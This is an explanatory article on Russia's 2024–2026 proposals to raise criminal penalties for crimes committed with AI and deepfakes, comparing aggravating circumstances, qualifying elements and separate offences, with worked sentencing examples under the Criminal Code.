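# Russia's August 2026 bill on heavier criminal penalties for AI and deepfake crimes

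## The August 2026 bill and the criminal law it would change

On 12 August 2026 a Moscow business newspaper reported that a bill to toughen criminal liability for crimes committed with artificial intelligence (AI) and deepfakes had reached the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to make a person seem to say or do something they did not, or to make an invented person seem real. In Russia, only the Criminal Code can define crimes and set their punishments, so a bill of this kind has to amend it.

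Very little else about the bill is certain. The only report found is *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки* (2026), a news item in the daily Ведомости (Vedomosti). Its headline refers to harsher punishment "for deepfakes", and its one-sentence summary to harsher criminal liability for crimes that involve AI technologies and deepfakes. Searches did not find the bill's registration number, its sponsors, the articles it would amend, the penalties it proposes or the reasons its sponsors give in the explanatory note. These details may be public, since the Duma keeps an online record of the bills it receives, normally with the text and explanatory note attached, but this section does not draw on that record.

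The contents of the August bill are unknown, and it would be wrong to infer them from two better-known proposals of the same summer. One is a bill from the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR), a Duma party led by Leonid Slutsky. It was already before the chamber on 14 July, according to *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026), an article in parliament's own newspaper, Парламентская газета. The other is a draft by the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes, which its head, Alexander Bastrykin, made public on 28 July. Вести's *Бастрыкин предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с использованием ИИ* reported that this draft also covers VPNs and proxy servers, which hide an internet user's location. The summary of the August bill mentions neither. Although the timing would fit, no source found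 connects the August bill to the Committee's draft, so it is safer to treat the bill as a separate proposal.

### Deepfakes and the wider category of AI crime

Российская газета's *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, explains deepfakes to lay readers through their uses: swapping a face in a video, imitating a voice, or fabricating a whole scene in which someone says or does what they never said or did. All these examples imitate a real person. The LDPR bill's wording also covers invented people, such as a video caller who poses as a bank's security officer and whose face may belong to no real person. Such a caller deceives the viewer just as much, without stealing anyone's likeness.

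Russian lawyers do not agree on a definition. Vladimir Nikishin, who directs an institute of information and media security at a Moscow law university, puts this first among the obstacles in his slides, *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом* (Никишин, 2026). He says the lack of a uniform approach makes it considerably harder to design effective measures against fakes. English-speaking countries commonly use the word "deepfake" in legislation, while other countries tend to describe the use of the technology instead.

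"Crimes committed with AI" is a much larger class than crimes committed with deepfakes. Someone who has a chatbot polish the script for a fraudulent phone call, or has a model write malicious code, has used AI but made no deepfake. A photograph doctored by hand in ordinary editing software may deceive just as well as a deepfake, but it isn't one because no AI was used to make it. The summary of the August bill joins the two ideas with an "and", which leaves the bill's reach open. A broad reading would cover the polished script, while a narrow one would cover only convincing imitations of people. Because AI is now so commonly used for ordinary writing, a broad rule could apply to many frauds in which the technology made little difference to the victim.

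### Three ways to write a new tool into the Criminal Code

Suppose a man with no criminal record clones a young woman's voice, calls her mother and persuades her to send a small sum. This is already fraud under Article 159 of the Code, with or without AI. Part 1 of that article, which covers a lone offender and a small loss, carries up to two years in prison. A legislature that wants the use of a cloned voice to carry a heavier penalty has three ways to do so.

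One way to increase penalties is to add an **aggravating circumstance** to Article 63 of the Criminal Code, which lists the facts that weigh towards a heavier sentence for any crime. The list is closed, so a judge cannot add AI to it unless the law changes. A new entry would apply across the whole Code, from defamation to murder, but it would not raise the maximum sentence for any crime, so the caller's maximum would stay at two years.

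Other articles attach consequences to the mere presence of an aggravating circumstance. Under Article 56, a court can generally send a first-time offender to prison for a crime of minor gravity (one with a maximum of three years or less) only if it finds such a circumstance. So the caller, who would otherwise expect a fine or some form of compulsory labour, could go to prison. Under Article 62, a defendant who turns himself in and helps the investigation, or who makes good the harm, normally cannot receive more than two-thirds of the maximum term, but any aggravating circumstance removes that limit. For the gravest form of fraud, which has a maximum of ten years, the limit is six years and eight months, so a new entry in Article 63 would expose a cooperative defendant to up to three years and four months more.

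A **qualifying element** is written into the article on a particular crime and moves the offender to a part of that article with higher penalties. Part 2 of Article 159 already does this for fraud by a group acting on a prior agreement and for fraud that causes a citizen significant loss. If legislators added the use of a deepfake to that part, the caller's maximum would rise from two years to five. The crime would also move from minor to medium gravity, which would extend the period in which the state can prosecute from two years to six. A qualifying element has a stronger effect than an aggravating circumstance but covers fewer crimes. If the man had used the same cloned voice for extortion, nothing would change unless legislators had amended the article on extortion too. When an article already includes a fact as an element of the crime, Article 63 forbids the judge to treat that fact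 as aggravating as well.

The remaining technique is a **separate offence**, a new article that punishes the making or spreading of certain deepfakes in itself. The Code treats malicious software this way, since Article 273 punishes a person who writes a harmful program even if nobody runs it. A separate offence would matter most for people at the edge of a scheme. Vladimir Vedernikov, who heads the Justice Ministry's department for forensic policy, argued at a legal forum in St Petersburg in June 2026 that liability should extend to the maker of the deepfake, the organisers, the person who deceives the victim and those who profit. Antipov (2026), in *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком*, reported that Vedernikov made this conditional on the participants sharing a common intent. Where they do, the ordinary rules on accomplices already cover the maker. A separate offence would extend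 liability to cases where prosecutors cannot show that the maker knew what the fake was for.

A separate deepfake offence would have to distinguish criminal fakes from lawful ones, such as dubbing and satire. An aggravating circumstance or a qualifying element largely avoids that problem, because neither applies until a court has found another crime. Anton Tkachev, first deputy chair of the Duma's information policy committee, relied on this feature in defending the Investigative Committee's draft. *Закон об отягчении приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN могут принять* (Илюхин, 2026) quotes him as saying that millions of people use these technologies lawfully every day and that the draft concerns only their use for illegal acts.

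The evidence does not settle which technique the August bill uses. The phrase "crimes committed with" AI presupposes some crime other than the use of AI, which fits an aggravating circumstance or a qualifying element better than a separate offence. But the phrase is thin evidence, because journalists use the vocabulary loosely, and a headline about "punishment for deepfakes" could describe any of the three techniques. When an Interior Ministry plan on AI crime became public in September 2026, Сергеева's *МВД предложило сделать использование ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством* presented the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance. Парламентская газета's *Сенатор Шейкин оценил идею сделать применение ИИ отягчающим фактором при клевете* (2026) also has "aggravating factor" in its headline, but the article describes a new qualifying element for named crimes, which affects the maximum sentence differently.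 The title of an undated item by the Belarusian outlet NEXTA, *Russia plans to arrest for creating deepfakes*, is more misleading because it suggests a separate offence of making deepfakes, whereas the deputies whose bill it describes wanted to add a new attribute to several existing articles of the Criminal Code.

### How an amendment to the Criminal Code becomes law

The constitution gives the right to submit bills to the Duma only to the president, the Government, individual deputies and senators, the upper house as a body, regional legislatures and, on matters within their competence, the two highest courts. The Investigative Committee and the Interior Ministry do not have this right. Either can draft a bill, but the draft has no standing in parliament until someone with the right submits it.

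The 1996 law that brought the Criminal Code into force requires bills amending the Code to be submitted with official written reviews from the Government and the Supreme Court. The Government has objected to special penalties for AI. A negative review of that kind does not legally stop a bill, but it signals to deputies that the executive is unlikely to help pass it. A missing review is a more immediate problem, because the Duma can return the bill to its sponsors without debating its merits. The August bill may therefore have made less progress than "submitted" suggests. No information was found on whether the two reviews accompanied it.

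Once a bill has passed that check, the Duma's leadership assigns it to a committee, which for the Criminal Code is normally the committee on state-building and legislation. The committee studies the text, collects comments and recommends how the chamber should vote. The chamber then holds three votes, known as readings. At the first reading, deputies decide whether they accept the idea of the bill. Between the first and second readings, they can propose amendments, and the text may change substantially. Amendments can define a broad phrase like "with the use of artificial intelligence", or turn a proposed aggravating circumstance into a qualifying element in two or three articles. The third reading is a vote on the finished text as a whole. To pass, a bill needs 226 votes, a majority of all 450 seats, regardless of how many deputies are present.

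The bill then goes to the Federation Council, the upper house, which approves it by a majority of its members. The council is not required to debate criminal law bills, so the bill would also count as approved if the council did not act on it within fourteen days. Finally, the president has fourteen days to sign or reject the law, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a rejection.

If the bill became law, its heavier penalties would not apply to earlier crimes, because the constitution and Article 10 of the Criminal Code bar heavier penalties from applying retroactively. A fraud committed with a cloned voice in August 2026, for example, would be punished under the law in force that month.

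### The proposals from 2024 to December 2026

The August bill is one item in a sequence that mixes bills, drafts, official remarks and one general law on AI.

- **2024.** Deputies propose higher penalties for deepfake use in several named crimes. The bill that NEXTA described is probably this one.
- **April 2025.** President Vladimir Putin orders a study of whether the use of AI in a crime should become an aggravating circumstance, an instruction that Парламентская газета recalled in September 2026.
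- **24–26 June 2026.** At the St Petersburg legal forum Vedernikov calls deepfake crimes more dangerous than ordinary deception, since a fake voice or video raises the offender's chances of convincing the victim. These are an official's remarks, with no bill attached.
- **8 July 2026.** The Duma adopts Draft Law No. 1271570-8 on support for the development of AI. As the law firm Denuo explains in Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the adopted text is a framework that serves mainly as an incentive to developers.
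- **14 July 2026.** LDPR deputies, with the senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin, have a bill before the Duma that would add deepfake use to the aggravating circumstances in Article 63.
- **28 July 2026.** Bastrykin announces the Investigative Committee's draft. On the same day Tkachev suggests that it could become law in the autumn.
- **12 August 2026.** Ведомости reports the bill that is the subject here.
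- **18 August 2026.** Communist deputies submit a bill that would oblige those who provide access to large AI models to label content, according to РИА Новости's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026), a report by the state news agency. It came within a week of the August criminal bill and is easy to confuse with it, but it concerns the duties of providers and not the sentences of offenders.
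- **September 2026.** Russia elects a new Duma.
- **24–25 September 2026.** News emerges that the Interior Ministry, with the Justice Ministry and other agencies, is preparing amendments to the Criminal Code and the Code of Administrative Offences. They would add a qualifying element to the articles on defamation, unlawful access to computer information and malicious software, among others. The senator Artem Sheikin supports the idea in general but reserves final judgement until there is a specific text.
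- **4 October 2026.** Yevgeny Masharov, a member of a commission of the Civic Chamber, a state advisory body, proposes that courts treat fraudsters' use of AI as an aggravating circumstance. Митрофанов (2026), in *Использование ИИ мошенниками*, reported the proposal without any reference to the August bill.

No later step on any of the criminal proposals, up to 5 December 2026, has come to light.

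### The bill after the September election

The August bill reached the Duma at a bad time for quick progress. The chamber does not normally sit in August, and its members were campaigning in the last weeks of their term. No report has turned up of a first reading, a return to the sponsors, a rejection or a withdrawal. Masharov's proposal of 4 October to make AI use an aggravating circumstance is slight indirect evidence that no general rule of this kind had become law by then, whether through the August bill or another. A public figure would hardly have asked for such a rule if the Code had already contained one. The proposal cannot show whether one has become law in the two months since.

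The election alone did not end the bill, because each new Duma inherits its predecessor's unfinished bills. In some other parliaments, such bills lapse when the chamber's term ends. A Russian bill also keeps the suffix showing which Duma received it, so the "-8" at the end of the AI framework law's number means it was submitted to the eighth Duma, elected in 2021. Bills can remain pending for years. Russia's law on the responsible treatment of animals entered the fifth Duma in 2010 and passed in the seventh, in December 2018.

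Under the constitution, a new Duma must meet within 30 days of the election, and the old one keeps its powers until then. The ninth Duma therefore took over by about 20 October. Its new committees set their own order of work, and it has no deadline for taking up bills left by the previous Duma. Much depends on whether the bill's sponsors are still in parliament, because a deputy who loses his seat can no longer submit bills or press for a hearing from within the chamber. If the sponsors of the August bill were re-elected, or included a senator, they can push for a first reading. If none of them remain, the bill could sit untouched for years, or the committee could remove it along with other leftover bills.

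Tkachev's forecast of a law in the autumn, "after the new Duma begins work", does not change this picture much, because he was talking about the Investigative Committee's draft. The Interior Ministry's plan may matter more, though Парламентская газета reported in late September that no text had been published. If the ministry finishes it, the natural route into parliament is a Government bill. Every other Criminal Code bill needs reviews from two bodies, one of which is the Government, so deputies with their own proposal would be seeking the opinion of an institution that was preparing a competing one.

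## The case for a heavier sentence whenever AI is used

No one has reported any published reasons from the sponsors of the August bill, so the best guide to the case for it is the arguments for two related proposals from July 2026. Both would do roughly what the headline about the August bill describes. They would work through Article 63, the list of aggravating circumstances, so the heavier treatment would apply to every crime in the Code. Their supporters think a person who commits a crime with these tools is more dangerous than someone who commits the same crime without them, but they have an important disagreement about which tools should count.

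### The LDPR bill and its two kinds of fake

LDPR deputies and two senators submitted bill 1288702-8 on 14 July. According to Парламентская газета, it would add an entry to Article 63 for the unlawful use of video, audio, images or other audiovisual material made with AI "or other technical means of processing information". The material must either reproduce or imitate the words or actions of a particular person who never said or did them, or present a person whose identity the technology generated.

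Российская газета mentioned only AI in its summary and left out the phrase about other technical means. Because of that phrase, the bill would also cover a photograph that a blackmailer doctored by hand, and a prosecutor would not need to show whether AI or ordinary editing software produced it. The extra penalty would not apply to text alone, so a fraudster who used a chatbot to write flawless fake letters from a bank would not face it unless the letters came with a fake face or voice.

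Covering invented people, such as the bank's non-existent security officer, makes sense if the rule is meant to protect the person deceived. A rule limited to stolen likenesses would also be simple to evade, since software can generate an invented face as easily as it copies a real one.

In their explanatory note, as Российская газета reports it, the sponsors argue that deepfakes are so lifelike that criminals can use them to mislead people and commit fraud, defamation and other crimes, including crimes against public safety. Коммерсантъ's *ЛДПР предложила признать применение дипфейков отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026) adds that the sponsors think deepfakes make a crime harder to prove. A longer sentence does not help an investigator find the culprit, so this second point supports heavier penalties only as an argument about deterrence. If offenders who use deepfakes escape conviction more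 often, those who are convicted should face longer sentences to keep the crime unattractive.

Российская газета called the bill exceptionally important and suggested that it might take effect as early as September. That was optimistic, because the bill was submitted in mid-July of an election year and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko had already written that the Government's objections to similar bills still applied.

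### The Investigative Committee's wider draft

The Investigative Committee wants a much broader entry. By 25 June it was already calling for a change to Article 63, according to *СК предложил считать отягчающим фактором использование ИИ при преступлении* (2026), an item in the weekly Аргументы и факты. Bastrykin gave the details on 28 July in an interview with the news agency Interfax. Кашинская's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026), published by the business radio station BFM, quotes the draft's wording, which covers any crime committed with "information and communication technologies, including artificial intelligence technologies".

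Because of the word "including", the draft would reach crimes in which AI played no part. AI is one example in a class that also covers phones, messaging apps and the internet, as well as VPNs and proxy servers, which the headlines put next to AI. As Antipov's *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* (2026) explains, the Code already treats committing a crime with VPNs or proxy servers that open blocked resources as an aggravating circumstance. The wider entry would presumably cover the same tools when an offender uses them for something else, such as hiding where a call comes from.

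Bastrykin said Russian law has no universal rule that both raises liability for any criminal use of these technologies and discourages people from it. Parliament could instead add qualifying elements one article at a time, but he argued against relying on that because such additions will never cover every possible act and very detailed wording can go out of date as the technology changes. He would rather start with a universal rule and add narrower ones afterwards. The Committee is also preparing a separate package of bills on criminal deepfakes with several ministries, but no source connects that package with the August bill.

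He used extreme examples to show how far the gap extends. Вести quotes him as saying that offenders can use these technologies even to commit murder or drive someone to suicide, and Antipov's fuller account of the interview adds sexual crimes, terrorism and extremism.

Murder is the better of the two headline examples. Article 110, on driving a person to suicide, already has a qualifying element for acts committed over the internet, so legislators have closed part of the gap there. Someone who uses a friend's cloned voice to lure a victim to a deserted place and kills them commits murder under Article 105, which raises the penalty for showing a killing publicly online but not for using technology to carry one out. Hardly anyone drafting that article would think to add cloned voices, and a universal entry is meant to cover such omissions.

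Левшина (2026), in *В СК решили считать ИИ и VPN отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников*, quotes Bastrykin as saying that the rule should apply above all where the technology is the main means of committing the crime or multiplies the harm. His examples were online fraud, illegal trade in data and attacks on critical information infrastructure. He ruled out heavier sentences for merely formal use of a smartphone or a network. This seems to conflict slightly with *Бастрыкин выступил за отягчение приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN* (2026), a report by the city news channel Москва 24 that says the rule would let courts cover all acts without exception. The two statements are compatible if he meant every type of crime but only serious uses of the technology.

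The wording that BFM quoted contains no such limit, so judges would have to supply it themselves. Drafters could add one modeled on part 1.1 of Article 63, which allows a judge to treat drunkenness as aggravating after weighing the circumstances of the crime and the offender's character. The article's main list of aggravating circumstances gives judges no comparable choice. A similar clause for technology would turn Bastrykin's assurance into law and strengthen his case.

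The Committee can also cite its caseload. Bastrykin says it investigated 36,600 criminal cases involving information technology in the past three years, but that total covers information technology of every kind, so we can infer little from it about how often AI was involved. He is not hostile to the technology itself, and said the Committee's own software went through more than three thousand video files in one case and identified over 400 people.

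### What makes a crime with AI more dangerous

The simplest argument is that deepfakes are persuasive. Vedernikov, the Justice Ministry official, made this argument at the June forum. According to Antipov's earlier article, he said that a deepfake makes it easier for an offender to impersonate someone and get what he wants, including money.

This argument seems right about deepfakes. Most people avoid most frauds by hanging up on strangers and not sending money to people they don't know. A mother who hears a good clone of her daughter's voice in distress has no reason to be that cautious. But the argument doesn't justify punishing a fraudster more heavily because a chatbot improved his script, let alone because he used a phone.

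Anton Tkachev, the deputy who defended the Committee's draft, tried to extend the argument to AI in general. He told the television channel Звезда that a tool in a criminal's hands is a weapon. Касаткина (2026), in *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников*, quotes him comparing AI to a pistol, which is normal at a shooting range but an aggravating circumstance when someone kills with it. He is right about the law, because Article 63 lists the use of weapons. The analogy is strong where the AI does the damage, as when a mother believes a cloned voice. It is weak where the AI is incidental, because a shooter needs the pistol, but a fraudster who used a chatbot to correct his spelling could have committed the fraud without it.

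Article 63 contains a better analogy for defenders of the LDPR bill than the pistol, though none of these supporters seems to have mentioned it. Using an official's uniform or documents to commit a crime is already an aggravating circumstance, presumably because people lower their guard for a policeman. A cloned voice exploits the same trust more cheaply, and it can imitate a boss or a daughter as well as an official.

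As further reasons, Tkachev said that fraudsters already fake the voices and images of relatives, that a Ukrainian psychological operations unit produces fairly good deepfakes, and that people increasingly trust technology without checking the source. He also cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about an approaching singularity (the point at which AI becomes superintelligent and fully autonomous), and argued that criminals with such a tool would be far more dangerous. If he is right about where AI is heading, that supports a flexible rule more than it supports longer sentences now, because a list of today's techniques would miss new ones.

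Alexander Tolmachev, another deputy, was more concerned with scale. In *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026), an article on the news site Life.ru, he said that digital tools let offenders target many victims in a short time. He was especially worried about children and described offenders who threaten to send fake photographs to a child's friends unless the child hands over the parents' money. He also mentioned bullying, recruitment and schemes that get young people to lend out their bank cards for stolen money. He said offenders should understand that using AI, neural networks or proxies will make their sentence heavier.

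Yevgeny Masharov of the Civic Chamber made a similar argument in October 2026, though only about fraud. According to Митрофанов, Masharov thinks a tougher rule would help against the organised groups behind remote fraud. Masharov said their schemes change about once a week, and that AI helps them keep improving the scripts they use on victims and get past protective systems. He added that such crime remains common despite efforts to teach people about money and technology. Митрофанов gives no data from Masharov for the weekly figure, but the mechanism is plausible, because a language model can rewrite a script in seconds and a gang can test many versions on many people.

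Another reason is anonymity. Bastrykin argued that widely available digital tools make crimes easier to commit and the people behind them harder to identify. Only this reason applies to VPNs and proxy servers, since they don't make lies more convincing.

Supporters tend to present these arguments together, but the arguments justify different rules. If persuasiveness makes the crime worse, the LDPR bill is about right, since it covers convincing imitations of people but not text. If the concern is scale, the rule has to cover chatbots that write scripts, which the Committee's draft does and the LDPR bill does not. The anonymity argument would also apply to VPNs. Someone convinced only by Vedernikov's argument could consistently back the LDPR bill and reject the Committee's draft.

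Парламентская газета reports that Artem Sheikin, the senator who commented on the Interior Ministry's plan in September, would raise liability where AI was truly the instrument of the offence and made it larger or more harmful. This test would limit the scale argument to the cases where it is strongest. It would cover using a chatbot to send ten thousand tailored messages, but not using one to correct a single letter.

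### What a new entry in Article 63 does to a sentence

A Russian judge starts from the range of penalties set by the article, and the part of that article, that fits the crime. Article 60 then requires the judge to weigh how dangerous the crime was, who committed it and what counts for and against that person. A court can therefore already consider a cloned voice as one sign of how dangerous the crime was, but it cannot call the voice an aggravating circumstance, because the list in Article 63 is closed. The 2012 version of that list, available in English in the University of Nottingham's *Aggravating factors*, begins with repeat offending, grave consequences, acting in a group and an especially active role in the crime. Legislators have since added other entries, including one on accessing blocked resources.

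An entry in the list does not add a fixed number of months to a sentence. The judge decides how much weight to give it within the existing range. The rule against counting a fact twice would also apply. For example, selling drugs over the internet is already a qualifying element under Article 228.1, so if the Committee's draft became law, a court that convicted a dealer under that provision could not count the website again as "information and communication technologies".

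The larger effects come from other articles, which withdraw certain benefits once the court finds any aggravating circumstance. A first-time offender loses the protection from prison for a minor crime under Article 56, and the Article 62 limit of two-thirds of the maximum sentence no longer applies. An offender who signed a cooperation agreement before trial loses a lower limit of half the maximum.

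This gives Bastrykin's murder example practical weight. Murder without qualifying elements has a maximum of fifteen years, so a killer who gives himself up now faces at most ten. If he lured his victim with a cloned voice and the court treated that as aggravating, he could face all fifteen. Those five extra years compare with an extra three years and four months for someone who gives himself up after the gravest form of fraud, yet most supporters of the entry defend it with stories about fraud.

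Article 15 divides crimes into four categories of gravity according to their maximum penalty. A court can lower a crime by one category if there are mitigating circumstances and no aggravating ones, and if the sentence is fairly short, which for a grave crime means no more than five years. A fraudster with no record who uses a cloned voice to take 300,000 rubles and then repays the money has still committed a grave crime under part 3 of Article 159 because of the sum, and faces a maximum of six years.

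If the court sentences the defendant to three years and lowers the category of his crime to medium gravity, he can ask for parole after one year instead of eighteen months. His conviction expires three years after he completes the sentence instead of eight, and he would normally serve his time in an open settlement instead of a closed colony. If AI use were an aggravating circumstance, the court could not lower the category, and he would lose these benefits even if his sentence were still three years.

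### The cloned voice and the 4,000 rubles

If the man who clones a young woman's voice and calls her mother gets 4,000 rubles, that is enough for a criminal charge under the Code's long-standing thresholds, since fraud of up to 2,500 rubles is normally an administrative offence. It is too little to count as significant loss to a citizen, which starts at 5,000 rubles. He also acted alone, so part 1 of Article 159 applies, with a maximum sentence of two years.

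He then confesses. An admission after the police have caught him with the recording may not be enough for Article 62, so in this example he walks into a police station before anyone suspects him. Article 62 then limits his sentence to two-thirds of the 24-month maximum, or 16 months. If there is an aggravating circumstance, that limit does not apply and the maximum is 24 months again.

That comparison is correct, but it applies to fewer people than one might expect. If this is the man's first conviction, he cannot currently be imprisoned under Article 56, so the change for him is from no prison to a possible 24 months. If he is a recidivist as the Code defines the term, he has already lost the two-thirds limit, because recidivism is an aggravating circumstance. The increase from 16 to 24 months applies to someone in between, such as a man with a live conviction for another minor crime, who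 is no longer a first-time offender but whose earlier conviction does not count towards recidivism.

A simplified trial also lowers the maximum sentence. A defendant accused of a minor crime who accepts the charge can ask for one, but the prosecutor and the victim have to agree. The court then does not examine the evidence in full, and Article 62 limits the sentence to two-thirds of the maximum, whether or not there are aggravating circumstances. If the defendant also turned himself in and there are no aggravating circumstances, the two reductions apply one after the other, which lowers a 24-month maximum to 16 months and then to 10 months and 20 days.

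| Offender, who turned himself in | Type of trial | Longest prison term now | Longest prison term if AI use is aggravating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | Ordinary | None | 24 months |
| No earlier conviction | Simplified | None | 16 months |
| Live conviction for another minor crime | Ordinary | 16 months | 24 months |
| Live conviction for another minor crime | Simplified | 10 months 20 days | 16 months |
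| Recidivist | Ordinary | 24 months | 24 months |

These are maximums, and few sentences for a fraud of this size would come near them. A court could still suspend the sentence. It could also drop the case against a first-time offender who had repaid the mother and reconciled with her, because an aggravating circumstance does not in itself rule that out.

Even so, the table is awkward for the bill's supporters. Tolmachev wants offenders to know that AI will make their sentence heavier, but the recidivist's maximum sentence does not change. The biggest change is for offenders with a clean record, followed by those who have only a minor conviction and came forward voluntarily. A judge could still give the recidivist more time within the same range, but judges can already do that by treating the cloned voice as a sign of how dangerous the crime was.

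The same problem arises with the organised groups that worry Masharov. Involvement of an organised group is already a qualifying element of fraud under part 4 of Article 159, which carries a maximum of ten years, so a court cannot count it again as an aggravating circumstance. A member who signs a cooperation agreement therefore faces at most five years, provided nothing else aggravates the crime. If AI use became an aggravating circumstance, members of gangs that use cloned voices would lose that limit. Investigators depend on insiders to tell them who made the fakes and who ran the scheme, but these insiders would have less to gain by talking. Judges could still reward them with short sentences, but there would be no guarantee.

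The new entry would also do little about scale. Suppose the man automates his calls and takes 4,000 rubles from each of a hundred mothers. If the court treats the calls as a hundred separate minor crimes, Article 69 limits the total sentence to one and a half times the maximum for a single crime, or three years. If it treats them as one continuing fraud of 400,000 rubles, part 3 of Article 159 applies and the maximum is six years. Listing AI as an aggravating circumstance would allow the court to imprison him for the separate crimes even if he had a clean record, which is a real gain for anyone who shares Tolmachev's concern. But it would not raise either maximum. To do that, deputies would have to amend Article 159.

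## The case for higher penalties in named crimes

In September 2024 two members of parliament tried to amend Article 159 and five other articles. Their bill would have made the use of a person's face or voice a qualifying element of six named crimes and left all other crimes unchanged. For those six, it could have raised an offender's maximum sentence, which a new entry in Article 63 cannot do.

### The bill of September 2024

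The sponsors of bill 718538-8 were Yaroslav Nilov, an LDPR deputy who headed the Duma's committee on labour and social policy, and Senator Alexei Pushkov, who chaired the upper house's commission on information policy. In June 2024, while the bill was still a draft, Nilov told the newspaper Izvestia that forged voices had left many people with nothing and that the Criminal Code should reflect modern realities, according to www1.ru's *Criminal liability may be introduced in Russia for deepfakes*. The draft named defamation, theft, fraud, extortion, and causing property damage by deception or abuse of trust. The last of these covers dishonest gains made without taking property. By September the sponsors had added fraud in the field of computer information.

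The criminologist Inna Alikhadzhieva quotes the new element in *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности* (2025), a detailed critique of the bill. The element covers acts committed with the image or voice of the victim or another person, "including falsified or artificially created" ones, or with their biometric personal data. Biometric data are physical characteristics, such as a face or fingerprint, used to identify a person.

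The bill lists image and voice separately from biometric data because a voice is biometric data when a bank uses it to identify a customer, but may not be in an ordinary phone call. In their explanatory note, the sponsors gave this reason and added that image and voice are what criminals most often use to deceive. Without the separate category, the man who cloned the young woman's voice could have argued that he had used no biometric data, because he used the clone to deceive her mother rather than an identification system.

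The element does not mention AI, so the court would not have to decide what AI is. But the word "including" extends it to genuine images and voices as well as fakes. Read literally, the bill would raise the penalty for people who have not made or used a deepfake, such as a blackmailer who threatens to publish a real photograph, or someone who illustrates a false story about a neighbour with an ordinary picture of him. It would also cover a thief who unlocks a sleeping man's phone by holding it up to his face and then empties his bank account.

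The phrase "another person" might not cover a fraudster who poses as a non-existent bank security officer, since an invented face is arguably not the image of another person. The LDPR's 2026 bill closes that gap by explicitly including generated identities.

Alikhadzhieva also found that the sponsors had worded the same idea in three ways. The extortion amendment refers to the victim and people close to the victim, the one on damage by deception refers to a person the victim knows, and the others refer to "another person". She asks why the fraud amendment does not name relatives, whom fraudsters are especially likely to imitate. "Another person" surely includes relatives, but defence lawyers would have used the inconsistency. Her worry about Article 272.1 is more serious. That article, which parliament added in late 2024, punishes the illegal use of computer data containing personal information,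 and a fraudster who played a stolen recording of a real voice might fall under both that article and the fraud amendment.

### How far the maximum sentence would move

www1.ru's *They Will Fight Back* reported when the bill reached the Duma that fraud with the new element would carry a fine of up to 400,000 rubles or up to six years in prison. Defamation would carry a fine of up to 1.5 million rubles, arrest for up to three months, or up to two years in prison.

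Under current law, someone who clones a voice to defraud a person of 4,000 rubles faces at most two years in prison. The 2024 bill would raise the maximum to six. It puts the offence in a new part 2.1 of Article 159, between parts 2 and 3, so its effect depends heavily on the kind of fraud committed.

| Fraud with a cloned voice | Maximum now | Maximum under the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| One offender, small loss | 2 years | 6 years |
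| Group acting on a prior agreement, or significant loss to a citizen | 5 years | 6 years |
| Loss above 250,000 rubles | 6 years | 6 years |
| Organised group, or loss above 1 million rubles | 10 years | 10 years |

The bill triples the maximum sentence for the smallest frauds but leaves it unchanged for the largest, which fits badly with Nilov's reasons. Victims left with nothing by a forged voice will often have lost more than 250,000 rubles, and the offenders in those cases already face six or ten years. It is also hard to see why taking 4,000 rubles with a cloned voice should carry the same maximum as taking 900,000 rubles with an ordinary lie.

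The jump to six years also moves the crime from minor gravity straight to grave. The state would have ten years to prosecute instead of two. The man could no longer ask for a simplified trial, which is open only to people accused of minor or medium-gravity crimes. If he repaid the mother and reconciled with her, a court could no longer drop the case without first convicting him and then lowering the category of his crime.

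Under the 2024 bill, an offender who turned himself in before anyone suspected him would still have his sentence limited to two-thirds of the maximum, or four years, because a qualifying element does not count as an aggravating circumstance. The difference between the bill and a new entry in Article 63 is greatest for a recidivist, because the new entry would leave his maximum at two years, while the bill would raise it to six.

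The 2024 bill would also affect people who never make the call. Under Article 30, preparing a crime is punishable only if the crime is grave or especially grave. If police caught the man today with a finished voice clone and the mother's number, but before he dialled, they could not charge him with preparing such a small fraud. Under the bill they could, and he would face up to three years, half the maximum for the completed crime. The bill would therefore cover some of the same conduct as a separate offence of making deepfakes, provided that prosecutors could prove what he intended to do with the clone.

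The drafters could have avoided most of this by adding deepfakes to part 2 of Article 159. The man could then still have had a simplified trial or a reconciliation.

For defamation, the increase is much smaller than it looks from the bill's figures. Online defamation already carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to a million rubles, and a false accusation of a grave crime carries up to five years. The bill would have added half a million rubles to the fine for an online deepfake and left the prison term unchanged. It would have raised the prison maximum only for a fake shared privately, for example by sending it to the victim's employer, because simple defamation carries no prison term. Such cases are probably a minority. Efremova and Russkevich, two legal scholars whom Alikhadzhieva quotes, doubt that a deepfake outside the online world is even imaginable.

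### What became of the bill

In TASS's *Russia may adopt bill on punishment for deepfakes use in summer*, Pushkov called the law unprecedented because Russia had never had a punishment for falsifying video and voices. He did not expect a quick result, but hoped the Duma would pass it at first reading by summer 2025 and revise it afterwards.

Nothing suggests that this happened. The Government had asked the sponsors to rework the text, and the bill was still pending when Alikhadzhieva's article appeared in April 2025. No report of a first reading, rejection or withdrawal has come to light since. The bill had almost certainly not become law by September 2026, because the Interior Ministry was then proposing to add a qualifying element to the defamation article, an addition the bill would already have made. If nobody has withdrawn or rejected the bill, the new Duma has inherited it.

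### The Interior Ministry's list

Sergei Kalinin, first deputy head of the ministry's department for combating the criminal use of information technology, made the ministry's plan public. Lenta.ru's *В МВД предложили сделать использование ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством при клевете* (2026) reported the remarks he made to TASS. The crimes he named were defamation, the creation of malicious software and unlawful access to computer information. He also stressed prevention, which he wanted to base on the Government's digital literacy policy.

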